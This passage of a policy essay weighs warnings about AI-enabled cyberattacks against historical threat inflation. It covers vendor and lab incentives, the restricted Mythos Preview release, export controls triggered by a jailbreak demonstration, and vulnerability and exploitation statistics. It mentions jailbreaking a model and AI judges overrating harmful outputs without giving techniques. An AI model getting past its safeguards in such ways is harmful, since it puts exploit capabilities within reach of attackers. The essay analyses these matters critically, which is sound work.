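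**Security vendors** gain customers when people fear attacks. Small's *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (2026) lists CrowdStrike among the companies with early access to Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* lists Cisco and Broadcom, which also sell security products, among the launch partners. A vendor does better by saying that attacks will succeed against anyone who has not bought its product than by saying that attack is literally unstoppable, because few people would pay for a defense if they believed that. AISLE, the startup that compared Mythos with small open-weight models, sells its own AI tools for finding flaws, so it had a reason to play Mythos down.

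**Intelligence agencies** can gain authority, as the NSA did under Trump's June order, along with money and early access to models. They also usually suffer more for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes, so they have a reason to warn too often. But the NSA attacks foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and it loses access whenever defenders repair a flaw it was exploiting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge of frontier AI, objecting to leaving oversight "buried inside the national security apparatus."

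**Elected leaders** can win support by promising protection. In a Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. But leaders also want economic growth and credit for staying ahead of China, which gives them reasons to play down the danger. Trump's administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, then in September celebrated an accord based largely on self-policing.

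Safety organizations may attract more donations and attention when the danger from AI looks large, even though they do not sell AI. That incentive does not always lead them to support concentrated control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules, criticized the government's August framework because only the companies would know what it required.

### Who gains when people doubt it

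**Open-weight developers** cannot recall a model or block its users once people have downloaded it. A rule requiring developers to control who uses their models would therefore end open-weight releases. Investors in startups also benefit when more companies can build and sell AI.

There is money for this side of the argument too. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The researchers also searched 100 news articles for 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and conflicts with the national interest.

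These figures show which kinds of arguments appear in the news, but the researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The researchers also want the public to treat capture as an emergency, so critics of the industry use urgent language too.

**Chip makers** such as Nvidia sell more when more companies and countries build AI, and export limits shrink their market. But alarm can also help them, because a government that thinks AI will decide its survival may spend heavily on data centers, as Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to do. Nvidia was also among the companies with early access to Mythos Preview.

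**Rival laboratories** can win customers when the government removes a competitor's product, but the government may restrict their products next. The valuations of both OpenAI and Anthropic depended on customers around the world adopting their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had asked for relief from state AI laws. In September 2026, it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest hacking abilities, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to go public, so they had to convince investors that they would grow and governments that their models were safe.

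Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but also built competing models. When it told the White House about the jailbreak in June, it hurt a rival that it partly owned. Its interests alone do not show why it gave the warning.

### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic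 of "regulatory capture"*.

A week later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them worked with Anthropic. The company had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said he would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

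SB 53's exemption is good evidence against Stigler's version of capture, because startups below the threshold do not have to comply. Amodei's reply is less convincing about larger and foreign competitors. He opposed selling advanced American chips to China, and withholding them would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to compete with Anthropic. He gave national security as the reason and said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to businesses under Chinese control. His concern may be sincere even though the policy would also help his company. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models protects the company from competition much more directly than SB 53 does.

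Sacks may have had an interest too, given his background in venture capital, because venture capitalists often profit when startups face fewer rules. Wei and colleagues had already questioned the sincerity of some companies that accused others of regulatory capture. By their definition, Sacks would have to show that the state laws harmed the public and that Anthropic's influence had produced them, and Anthropic's warnings about AI establish neither.

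When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics made the related charge that its warning was marketing. Perry Metzger, who chairs the policy group Alliance for the Future, said the hype had "spread like wildfire". Small's article treats this as the same charge as regulatory capture, but a company can win customers through marketing without winning favorable rules through capture, and vice versa. Some of the hype came from outside Anthropic. The article's headline attributes to the company a warning about "weapons we can't even envision", but the text attributes those words to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher who does not work there.

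The warnings do not seem to have driven customers away. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in July that businesses kept paying premium prices for Anthropic's models despite complaints about costs and restrictions. In May, a month after the Mythos announcement, the company reached a valuation of $965 billion. This is consistent with the charge that the warnings are marketing, but Anthropic's models also ranked near the top of most independent tests, which would attract customers even if the company had issued no warnings.

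### The *Financial Times* count

The *Financial Times* analyzed official statements, social media posts and articles from 2026 by Anthropic or Amodei, and by OpenAI or Altman. About 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

The difference is large, but the word count includes both warnings that risk is high and reassurances that it is low, and both requests for restrictions and complaints about them. The rate also depends on how much a company publishes about other topics. If OpenAI published eight times as many words as Anthropic, mostly about new products, the two would have used about the same number of risk-related words. A high rate also does not show whether the speaker is sincere or whether the danger is real.

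Some technologists blamed Anthropic's warnings for the June export controls. The count cannot test this claim. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's reaction to concerns about Fable 5, though the official had a reason to blame the company. The warnings may still have made officials more ready to treat a jailbreak as an emergency.

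### What the controls cost Anthropic

If Anthropic hoped that fear of AI would protect its sales, the June controls had the opposite effect, because competitors could keep selling their models during the shutdown. Four days after the order, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that the government's power to shut Anthropic down was a difficulty for its planned share sale.

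Anthropic later listed the episode among the risks in its prospectus for investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned of "significant reputational harm" if the government took similar action again. A separate warning about "material revenue losses" concerned the company's February dispute with the Defense Department, during which Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Companies have legal reasons to list anything that might hurt them, so the prospectus does not show how much Anthropic lost in June.

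The loss is also weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The company may not have expected the government to restrict its products, and a cynical company that miscalculated would have lost just as much. A loss is better evidence of sincerity when the speaker could foresee it. Anthropic knew in April that withholding Mythos Preview from the public meant giving up sales, although it could also expect the publicity to help it later.

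When the government restricted its models, Anthropic argued that the immediate danger was small. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that the jailbreak demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is consistent with its April warning, because a model can be dangerous without safeguards even if one way around them achieves little. But the statement shows that a company that usually warns about AI can also have an interest in reassuring people.

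### Laboratories outside the room

The White House presented its unpublished review framework to companies on August 4, 2026. Smaller and open-source laboratories complained that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in private. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. But Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that a variety of smaller companies attended that day's meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if the smaller companies joined only part of the meeting.

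According to Nolan's sources, the framework applied to closed models that were state-of-the-art and posed a national security risk, but it did not clearly define either condition. It seemed to leave out open-weight models. This could help their developers catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles, but it could also hurt them if customers came to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

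The framework would also burden the large laboratories, because the review would delay a release and limit their own employees' access to the model. They might still benefit, as in the example of the $5 million review, if the process gave their products an official approval that others could not get. The secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check either of Wei and colleagues' conditions, that the policy harms the public and that the companies' influence produced it.

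### How to judge a warning from someone with an interest

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. An expert with no stake would warn them in 90% of the cases where it was real and 10% of the cases where it was not, so the expert's warning should raise their estimate to 90%. A company that profits from alarm would also warn in 90% of the real cases, but in 60% of the others, so its warning should raise their estimate only to 60%. The company's interest makes its warning weaker evidence, but gives people no reason to go below 50%. The same reasoning applies to a chip maker or investor who says the danger is small.

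People can learn much more from an independent test than from an argument about motives. AISI's results on Mythos Preview, for example, are useful whether Anthropic published its warning out of fear, ambition or both. A company that believes its own warning has less reason to avoid such tests, though a cynical company may also allow them if it expects to do well.

The remedy a speaker proposes can also be evidence of sincerity. A sincere speaker should be willing to accept rules that bind its own products and end when the danger does. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its April forecast that defense would win in the long run undercuts any case for permanent control, but its hidden limits on Fable 5 applied only to outsiders.

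Private records may be the best evidence of sincerity, because researchers can use them to compare what people told colleagues with what they told the public. Kiderlen-Wächter's admission in 1910 that neither France nor Britain wanted war is damaging because the German public was hearing the opposite. Most comparable records from AI companies and government agencies are still private.

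## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In the historical cases, archives, inspectors or satellites eventually showed how much of each warning was true. The table compares those cases with the three AI cases, where much of the evidence is still private or disputed.

| Case | Claim | Who held the evidence | Who could check it | Control sought | Control obtained | What later proved true |
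|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War plans before 1914 | An early attack can win quickly | General staffs | Few civilians saw the plans | Army control of war planning | Plans that civilians could not change in a crisis | Trenches favored defenders |
| Bombers, 1932 | "The bomber will always get through" | Air Staff | Other departments could not check its casualty figures | International control of aviation | None | Radar and fighters made day raids too costly |
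| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Soviet missiles will soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground | Intelligence agencies | Almost nobody outside them | More missiles and bases | A much larger missile force | Four Soviet launchers in mid-1961, not 500 |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Iraq has banned weapons, and containment will fail | Intelligence agencies | Energy Department experts, UN inspectors | Authority to invade | Authorization and invasion | No significant stockpiles or active programs |
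| Cyber warnings since 1991 | A catastrophic attack is coming | Agencies and security companies | Outsiders could check known attacks, not secret evidence | Security rules, monitoring, military powers | Voluntary standards, secret military powers, later pipeline rules | Costly attacks, but no digital Pearl Harbor |
| AI arguments, 2019–25 | Some inventions leave no defense, or only the AI leader will be safe | Mostly public arguments | Anyone could check the reasoning, not the forecasts | Surveillance, a national project, limits on models | GPT-2 delayed for nine months | Still open |
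| Claude Mythos, 2026 | The model surpasses nearly all people at finding and exploiting flaws | Anthropic | Partners and AISI, with permission | A restricted release | Access for about 200 organizations, then tiers | Large advance in exploits, less certain for finding flaws |
| US controls, June 2026 | A jailbreak puts dangerous abilities within foreigners' reach | Amazon, Anthropic, officials | Very few outsiders | Licenses for foreign access | An 18-day shutdown and lasting commitments | No public evidence of an existential threat |

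The five historical claims helped to produce offensive war plans, larger arsenals, an invasion and new military powers, but none of them gave a few people control of a technology. The League of Nations air force would have been a monopoly, but the great powers would not give up their own aircraft. In 2026, by contrast, one company and then one government department decided who could use a model. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to how people misjudge threats than to what happens when a few people control the technology.

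### Features that recur

Secret evidence is the most common feature. During the missile gap and before the invasion of Iraq, voters heard claims based on documents they could not read. Baldwin's speech is an exception, because anyone could work out how little time defenders had to find a bomber. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner are also exceptions, because they published their arguments in full. Secrecy did not always help the people raising the alarm, but it often delayed corrections. Eisenhower could not mention the U-2 photographs, and Baldwin could not describe the work on radar.

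Officials also treated worst-case estimates as forecasts. A worst case is harm that people should prepare for even if it is unlikely, whereas a forecast is what they expect. Suppose bombing has a 10% chance of killing 600,000 people and a 90% chance of killing 60,000, which averages to 114,000 deaths. A health ministry might sensibly plan for 600,000, but a cabinet deciding whether to resist Hitler should not assume that many. The missile gap fits this pattern less well, because the official figures were not simply worst cases. German planners before 1914 made the opposite mistake and relied on an attack that their own war games suggested would fail.

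Some of those who raised the alarm ignored how defenders could adapt. Baldwin assumed that fighters would always have to search the sky, but engineers demonstrated the principle of radar less than three years later. Supporters of invading Iraq dismissed containment, which was working. But the panel that warned Eisenhower in 1957 proposed shelters and faster takeoffs, and several of the cyber warnings were arguments for better security. Bostrom and Anthropic also took defense into account.

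Measures can also outlast the claims behind them. The American missile buildup continued for years after satellites disproved the missile gap. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department remained after the emergency controls ended. By contrast, OpenAI ended its restrictions on GPT-2 after nine months by releasing the full model. Anthropic's access tiers have not outlasted their justification, because outside tests have supported the claim about exploits.

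### How AI differs

Governments held most of the secret evidence in the older cases. A legislature could demand it, and an official inquiry could later publish it, as the Senate committee did with the evidence on the aluminum tubes. Companies hold much of the evidence on AI and can decide who tests an unreleased model.

AI also changes much faster than missiles did. American analysts took almost four years to correct their forecast of the Soviet force. Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so an inquiry that took four years would be studying an obsolete model. A claim about AI can be true when a government acts on it and out of date a year later. Any restriction therefore needs to expire unless officials justify it again with new evidence.

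An ICBM could not protect an airfield from other ICBMs, but a model that writes exploits can also help defenders find flaws and repair them. The June controls interrupted this work when they cut off users' access to Mythos 5.

Outsiders can also test an AI model before anyone attacks with it, whereas nobody could test the casualty forecasts of 1937 without a war. AISI's tests on a simulated network supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance.

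### Choosing cases because the warning was wrong

The missile gap and the Iraqi weapons are famous because the warnings were wrong, so they can't show how often grave warnings are wrong. A historian of exaggeration who picks five inflated warnings out of 100 will find the same thing whether 50 or 90 of the 100 were accurate. Histories of surprise attacks have the same problem in reverse, because they select accurate warnings that leaders ignored and so give the impression that warnings are usually right. Both kinds of case can still show how people come to misjudge warnings.

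The Cato Institute's *Assessing International Threats during and after the Cold War* argues that every threat accepted as significant in recent decades "has then been unwisely inflated". Even if that is true, it leaves out threats that people overlooked. A blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) criticizes alarm about Soviet power and terrorism but grants that people sometimes underestimate threats. Securitization research has a similar gap. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, complain that scholars generally neglect securitizing moves that fail.

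### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade Ukraine. President Joe Biden told his staff to share the evidence with allies and publish some of it. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) lists three aims, which were to counter Russian disinformation, unite the allies behind Ukraine, and reassure NATO's eastern members. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion* (Stars and Stripes, 2022) reported that day that almost everything the United States had predicted had happened.

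Many who heard the warnings did not believe them. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews, quotes a European foreign minister who told the American secretary of state, "I'm old enough to remember 2003". The Americans often hid where their most sensitive information came from, so allies had to take their word for it. Anyone could see Russian troops on commercial satellite images, but not what Vladimir Putin intended to do with them.

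French and German analysts thought Putin was bluffing, partly because they expected an invasion to fail. Russian officials estimated that 10% of Ukrainians would fight, about 4 million people and far more than the assembled force could handle. The analysts were right that an invasion would be difficult, but they wrongly assumed that the difficulty would stop him.

The Americans made the reverse mistake. They were right that Russia would attack, although two of the dates they suggested, January 20 and February 16, passed without an invasion. But they expected the attack to succeed. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) quotes a senior Ukrainian official who remembered being told that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days.

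That error affected policy, since people who wrongly believe that an attack is unstoppable may withhold the help that would stop it. In November 2021 Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons, and by his account it firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbor with three days to live, who gets pity but not "expensive medicines". In Britain, by contrast, the intelligence strengthened the case for sending anti-tank weapons, which proved important.

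The warnings also reached an audience that refused emergency measures. Ukraine's army commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wanted martial law so that he could legally move troops into position. President Volodymyr Zelenskiy feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and two days before the invasion his security council rejected martial law. Zaluzhnyi thinks the delay did the country serious harm, while others think that avoiding panic may have saved it. If Zaluzhnyi is right, the audience refused an extraordinary measure that was justified.

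Past mistakes seem to have led people to overcorrect. Iraq deceived American analysts before 1991, and they later believed it was hiding weapons that did not exist. European officials remembered that failure and doubted an accurate warning in 2022. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that the sudden collapse of the Afghan government in 2021 had made American analysts too pessimistic about Ukraine.

Publishing intelligence gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions, but it did not deter Putin. Jones adds that every published report helps an adversary work out who or what the United States is watching. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, doubted that more disclosure would have convinced the allies. He said they already had the evidence and were "seized with the conviction that this simply made no sense".

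### Threats to everyone

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears studied why powerful states often fail to act on dangers to all of humanity. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, includes the abstract of his dissertation. He compared the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He concluded that macrosecuritization, which presents a danger as a threat to all humanity, fails when great powers fear each other more than the shared danger. Three conditions influence the outcome:

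- how stable the balance of power is
- how much influence domestic groups have over the state, and what they want
- what leaders believe about the threat

His work helps explain how a government can exaggerate one danger while neglecting another. Building more missiles addressed American fears of a missile gap with the Soviet Union, but did little about the danger nuclear war posed to both countries. Similarly, if governments see AI mainly as a race with China, they have a reason to build it faster even if they also believe it could endanger everyone.

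According to Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023), Sears counted action on biological weapons, nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter as successes, and climate change, biodiversity loss and AI as failures. Belfield questions the biological weapons case, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. Uchaev and Kvartalnov say that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has succeeded. The number of successes therefore depends on whether a treaty is enough or the danger has to decrease.

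A warning may also come before people are ready to agree on it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of research that builds on Sears's work, says that when nuclear weapons were new, leaders disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time more people recognized the danger, states depended on the weapons and found them hard to give up. The risk in any one year may also seem too small to act on. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk is about 4% over a president's four-year term and about 63% over a century.

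This is a good argument for acting early on some dangers, but it does not settle who should have the power to act. In *Existential security*, their response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

### The year 2000 problem

When people act on a warning and the harm does not happen, the warning can look false and the precautions unnecessary. This is often called the prevention paradox. The best-known example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from a current year of 00 would calculate a 40-year-old's age as minus 60.

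About a year before the Y2K deadline, 59% of Americans in a poll that Newsday cites were somewhat or very concerned. President Bill Clinton set up a council to coordinate repairs, and an international center helped other countries. Scientific American puts the cost at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Only minor problems occurred on January 1, 2000. Skeptics said the danger had been exaggerated, while officials said they had averted it.

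The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* points out that software companies distributed repairs worldwide, so people who did nothing still benefited from other people's work. South Korea and Russia did little to prepare and had few problems, but comparing them with countries that prepared therefore gives the skeptics less support than it seems to.

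Suppose 1,000 companies repair their systems and 20 have failures, while another 1,000 do nothing and 25 have failures, a difference of five. Suppose also that 900 of the companies that did nothing received repaired software from their suppliers and failed at the same 2% rate as the first group. They account for 18 of the 25 failures, so the other seven happened among the 100 companies with no repairs. Since their failure rate was 7%, the repairs prevented about 50 failures per 1,000 companies, ten times the difference between the two groups.

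Y2K engineers could get better evidence by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and seeing what failed. Such tests found real faults, though many would have been inconvenient rather than disastrous, and some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted. If few serious attacks follow the warnings about Mythos, Anthropic may have exaggerated, or defenders may have repaired the flaws in time. A similar test could help people judge the warnings. Once Anthropic publishes the reports whose hashes it released in April 2026, researchers can try the exploits on old, unrepaired copies of the software and see how much damage they would have done.

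## Testing the claim against the evidence of 2026

In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) capable of "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, or how the botnet would survive and escape the police.

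### Making the claim testable

Amodei's warning specifies a target and a period, which many such warnings don't. To test a claim that attack is unstoppable, people also need to know the kind of attack and how much damage would be intolerable. Someone might claim that in 2028 gangs using AI will shut at least 50 of a country's 1,000 hospitals for a week or more, even if the hospitals double their spending on security. If the hospitals never increase their spending, the claim remains untested. If they double it and gangs shut 20 hospitals, the claim is false, even though 20 attacks succeeded. If gangs shut 80, the claim is true for hospitals in that year but could still be false for power grids.

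The argument for concentrated control has five premises, and each can fail in its own way.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI can carry out the attack | Models fail against a realistic, defended copy of the target |
| People would use it to cause intolerable harm | Attackers have had the capability for a year or more, and losses stay below the limit |
| Defense cannot adapt in time | Defenders repair flaws before attackers use them, or extra spending keeps losses below the limit |
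| Restricting access would prevent the harm | Attackers get an equivalent model before defenders finish their repairs |
| The chosen holder is safer than the alternatives | The holder leaks or misuses the model, or wider access does less harm |

Four kinds of measurement bear on these premises, and people often confuse them. Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. Discovery counts measure how many flaws people or models have found in real software, and exploitation counts measure how many of those flaws attackers have used. Measures of harm cover the money, records or lives lost.

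Benchmark results can mislead even about capability. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge rated 40% of attempts to get dangerous answers from one model as successful, but a person who read those answers found nothing usable in any of them. In another experiment, a very small model found all nine flaws planted in a test program when it had purpose-built tools, but without them it found none that a crash could confirm. A good score may therefore depend more on the tools than on the model.

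The number of flaws also falls sharply between discovery and attack. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software by early November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, could credit Anthropic with 442 published ones, and attackers had exploited two of those. The number may grow, since most of the findings were still secret.

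### What happened to the firms that got Mythos

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether a frontier model helps defenders. Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 large American members of Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. He counted the published flaws in each firm's products from October 2025 to September 2026, six months before and six months after the project's launch.

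Mosk compares growth rates. If the Chinese firms' count rose by 10% and the Glasswing firms' count rose by 140%, he would divide 2.4 by 1.1 and estimate that access to the model multiplied the count by about 2.2. His actual result is close to this. Firms with access published about 120% more flaws than he would have expected without it, or roughly 36 more per firm each month. The number of high-impact flaws was about two and a half times what he would have expected. When he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, so the result probably does not come from an older difference in trends.

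The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. They published an average of fewer than one flaw each per month before the launch, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm, and Chinese law restricts what they can disclose. When Mosk instead used 26 large firms from other countries, the estimated increase was only about 40% and much less certain. That comparison had to end in May, before Anthropic expanded the program, so it may have missed some of the effect. Access to Mythos probably increased discovery, but the estimate of how much depends heavily on the comparison group.

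Mosk also found that the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's new flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. If a group of firms goes from publishing 380 flaws a month to publishing 630, and attackers exploit 6.5 of them each time, the share falls from 1.7% to 1.0% even though attackers are just as active.

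Mosk writes in his summary that AI helped defenders fix flaws before attackers exploited them. His data support the narrower conclusion that attackers were not using the extra flaws. They might have found some later, or none at all. Mosk accepts this and adds that before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the exploits they used in those months. He can rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms, but not a moderate rise or fall.

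Attackers did not have Mythos during this period, so the study is evidence about a head start for defenders, but not about what happens once both sides have such a model.

Some of the benefit may have spread to other firms. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese firms. They had no access to Mythos and seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with it. Part of the decline in reports on the Glasswing firms' software may have begun before the launch.

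### Twice as many flaws

The number of published flaws across all software more than doubled in 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck also reports the number of flaws newly seen in attacks as a share of the number newly published, which was about 1.4% in November.

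Even if attackers exploit a steady share of discovered flaws, the number they exploit grows as fast as the number discovered. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000.

The share of flaws exploited fell, however, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). At those rates, if the number of flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited would rise by 47%, from 950 to 1,400. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number exploited rose by only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, so these flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others.

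Three organizations' counts of exploited flaws show how much attacks have grown. VulnCheck (2026) has the largest catalog. The US government keeps a smaller one, and KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts its entries. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports Google's count.

| Catalog | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| US government | 224 by late November | 324 by late November |
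| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The US government's figures, which cover the same part of each year, rose by 45%. Monthly rates are more informative for the other two catalogs because their 2026 data cover only part of the year. Google's count rose from about 11 to 18 exploited flaws a month, and VulnCheck's rose from about 74 to 131. Exploitation has increased substantially, though more slowly than the number of published flaws.

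VulnCheck's later figures are less comforting than its earlier ones. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and, if it counted the same way in November, another 868 in the next four and a half months or so, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. That would mean the exploited share stopped falling in the summer and attacks have since grown about as fast as discoveries. The jump is so large that a change in how VulnCheck collects its data could explain part of it.

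The share of published flaws that attackers exploit is also an unreliable measure of safety. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, omits it because more organizations can now register flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) similarly attributes the rise in published flaws both to AI and to changes in reporting. The share can therefore fall without anyone becoming safer. None of these counts measures harm, because a catalog lists a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or 1,000 hospitals.

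### Finding flaws and fixing them

Once someone publishes a flaw, users have to install the patch before attackers write an exploit. Garrity found that the median time between publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports much faster attacks in data from the security company Rapid7. The two datasets probably cover different flaws. A hospital that installs updates once a month waits about 15 days on average, which is soon enough for an attack after 80 days but too late for one in the first week.

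AI may be helping attackers most after a flaw becomes public. Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to use AI to study patches and turn known flaws into exploits than to discover new flaws. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that another firm's AI agent had found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Better discovery can therefore hurt users who patch slowly, because attackers also learn from every published flaw.

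Many users do patch slowly. Tenable, a security company, finds that organizations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The evidence is better for software makers. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by one large outside program, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

But Mosk's data cover only flaws that the 13 firms had fixed and published. Anthropic said that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies that the firms published about 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, publishing one month's discoveries would take almost two years.

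The backlog looks worst in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic had marked 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed in its public ledger. The company added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes between September and early November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) warns against judging the whole program by these numbers, because the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

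Many of the findings may also be wrong or unimportant. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidate flaws. The maintainers of curl judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanner did not describe security flaws. Since late October they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. This ordinary adaptation needs no emergency powers, but it shows attackers those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

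AI could write the patches too, though the results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. The flaws were unusually hard, and newer models may do better.

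Formal verification could help defenders more than faster patching. A programmer states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and someone writes a computer-checkable proof that the property holds. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to test, but a proof covers all of them. Such proofs used to take experts years, so very few programs had them. Anthropic and its partner Theorem have used Claude to write proofs for open-source software.

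If proofs become easy to produce, defenders can rule out a whole class of flaws instead of finding them one at a time. In the ten-flaw model, this would be like finding all ten flaws of that class. But a proof covers only the property someone thought to state, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system. It also doesn't prevent an employee from giving a password to a stranger.

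### The best case for the attacker

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a careful argument in September that AI favors attackers, which Alexander Martin (2026) summarizes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He argues that an attacker can tell at once whether an exploit has worked, so an AI agent can keep trying until it succeeds. A defender often has no such signal, since the absence of a breach may mean that the defense worked or that nobody attacked.

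Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an attacker's agent fails, it can usually try again. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company. A person therefore has to approve each important action, which slows the defense. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

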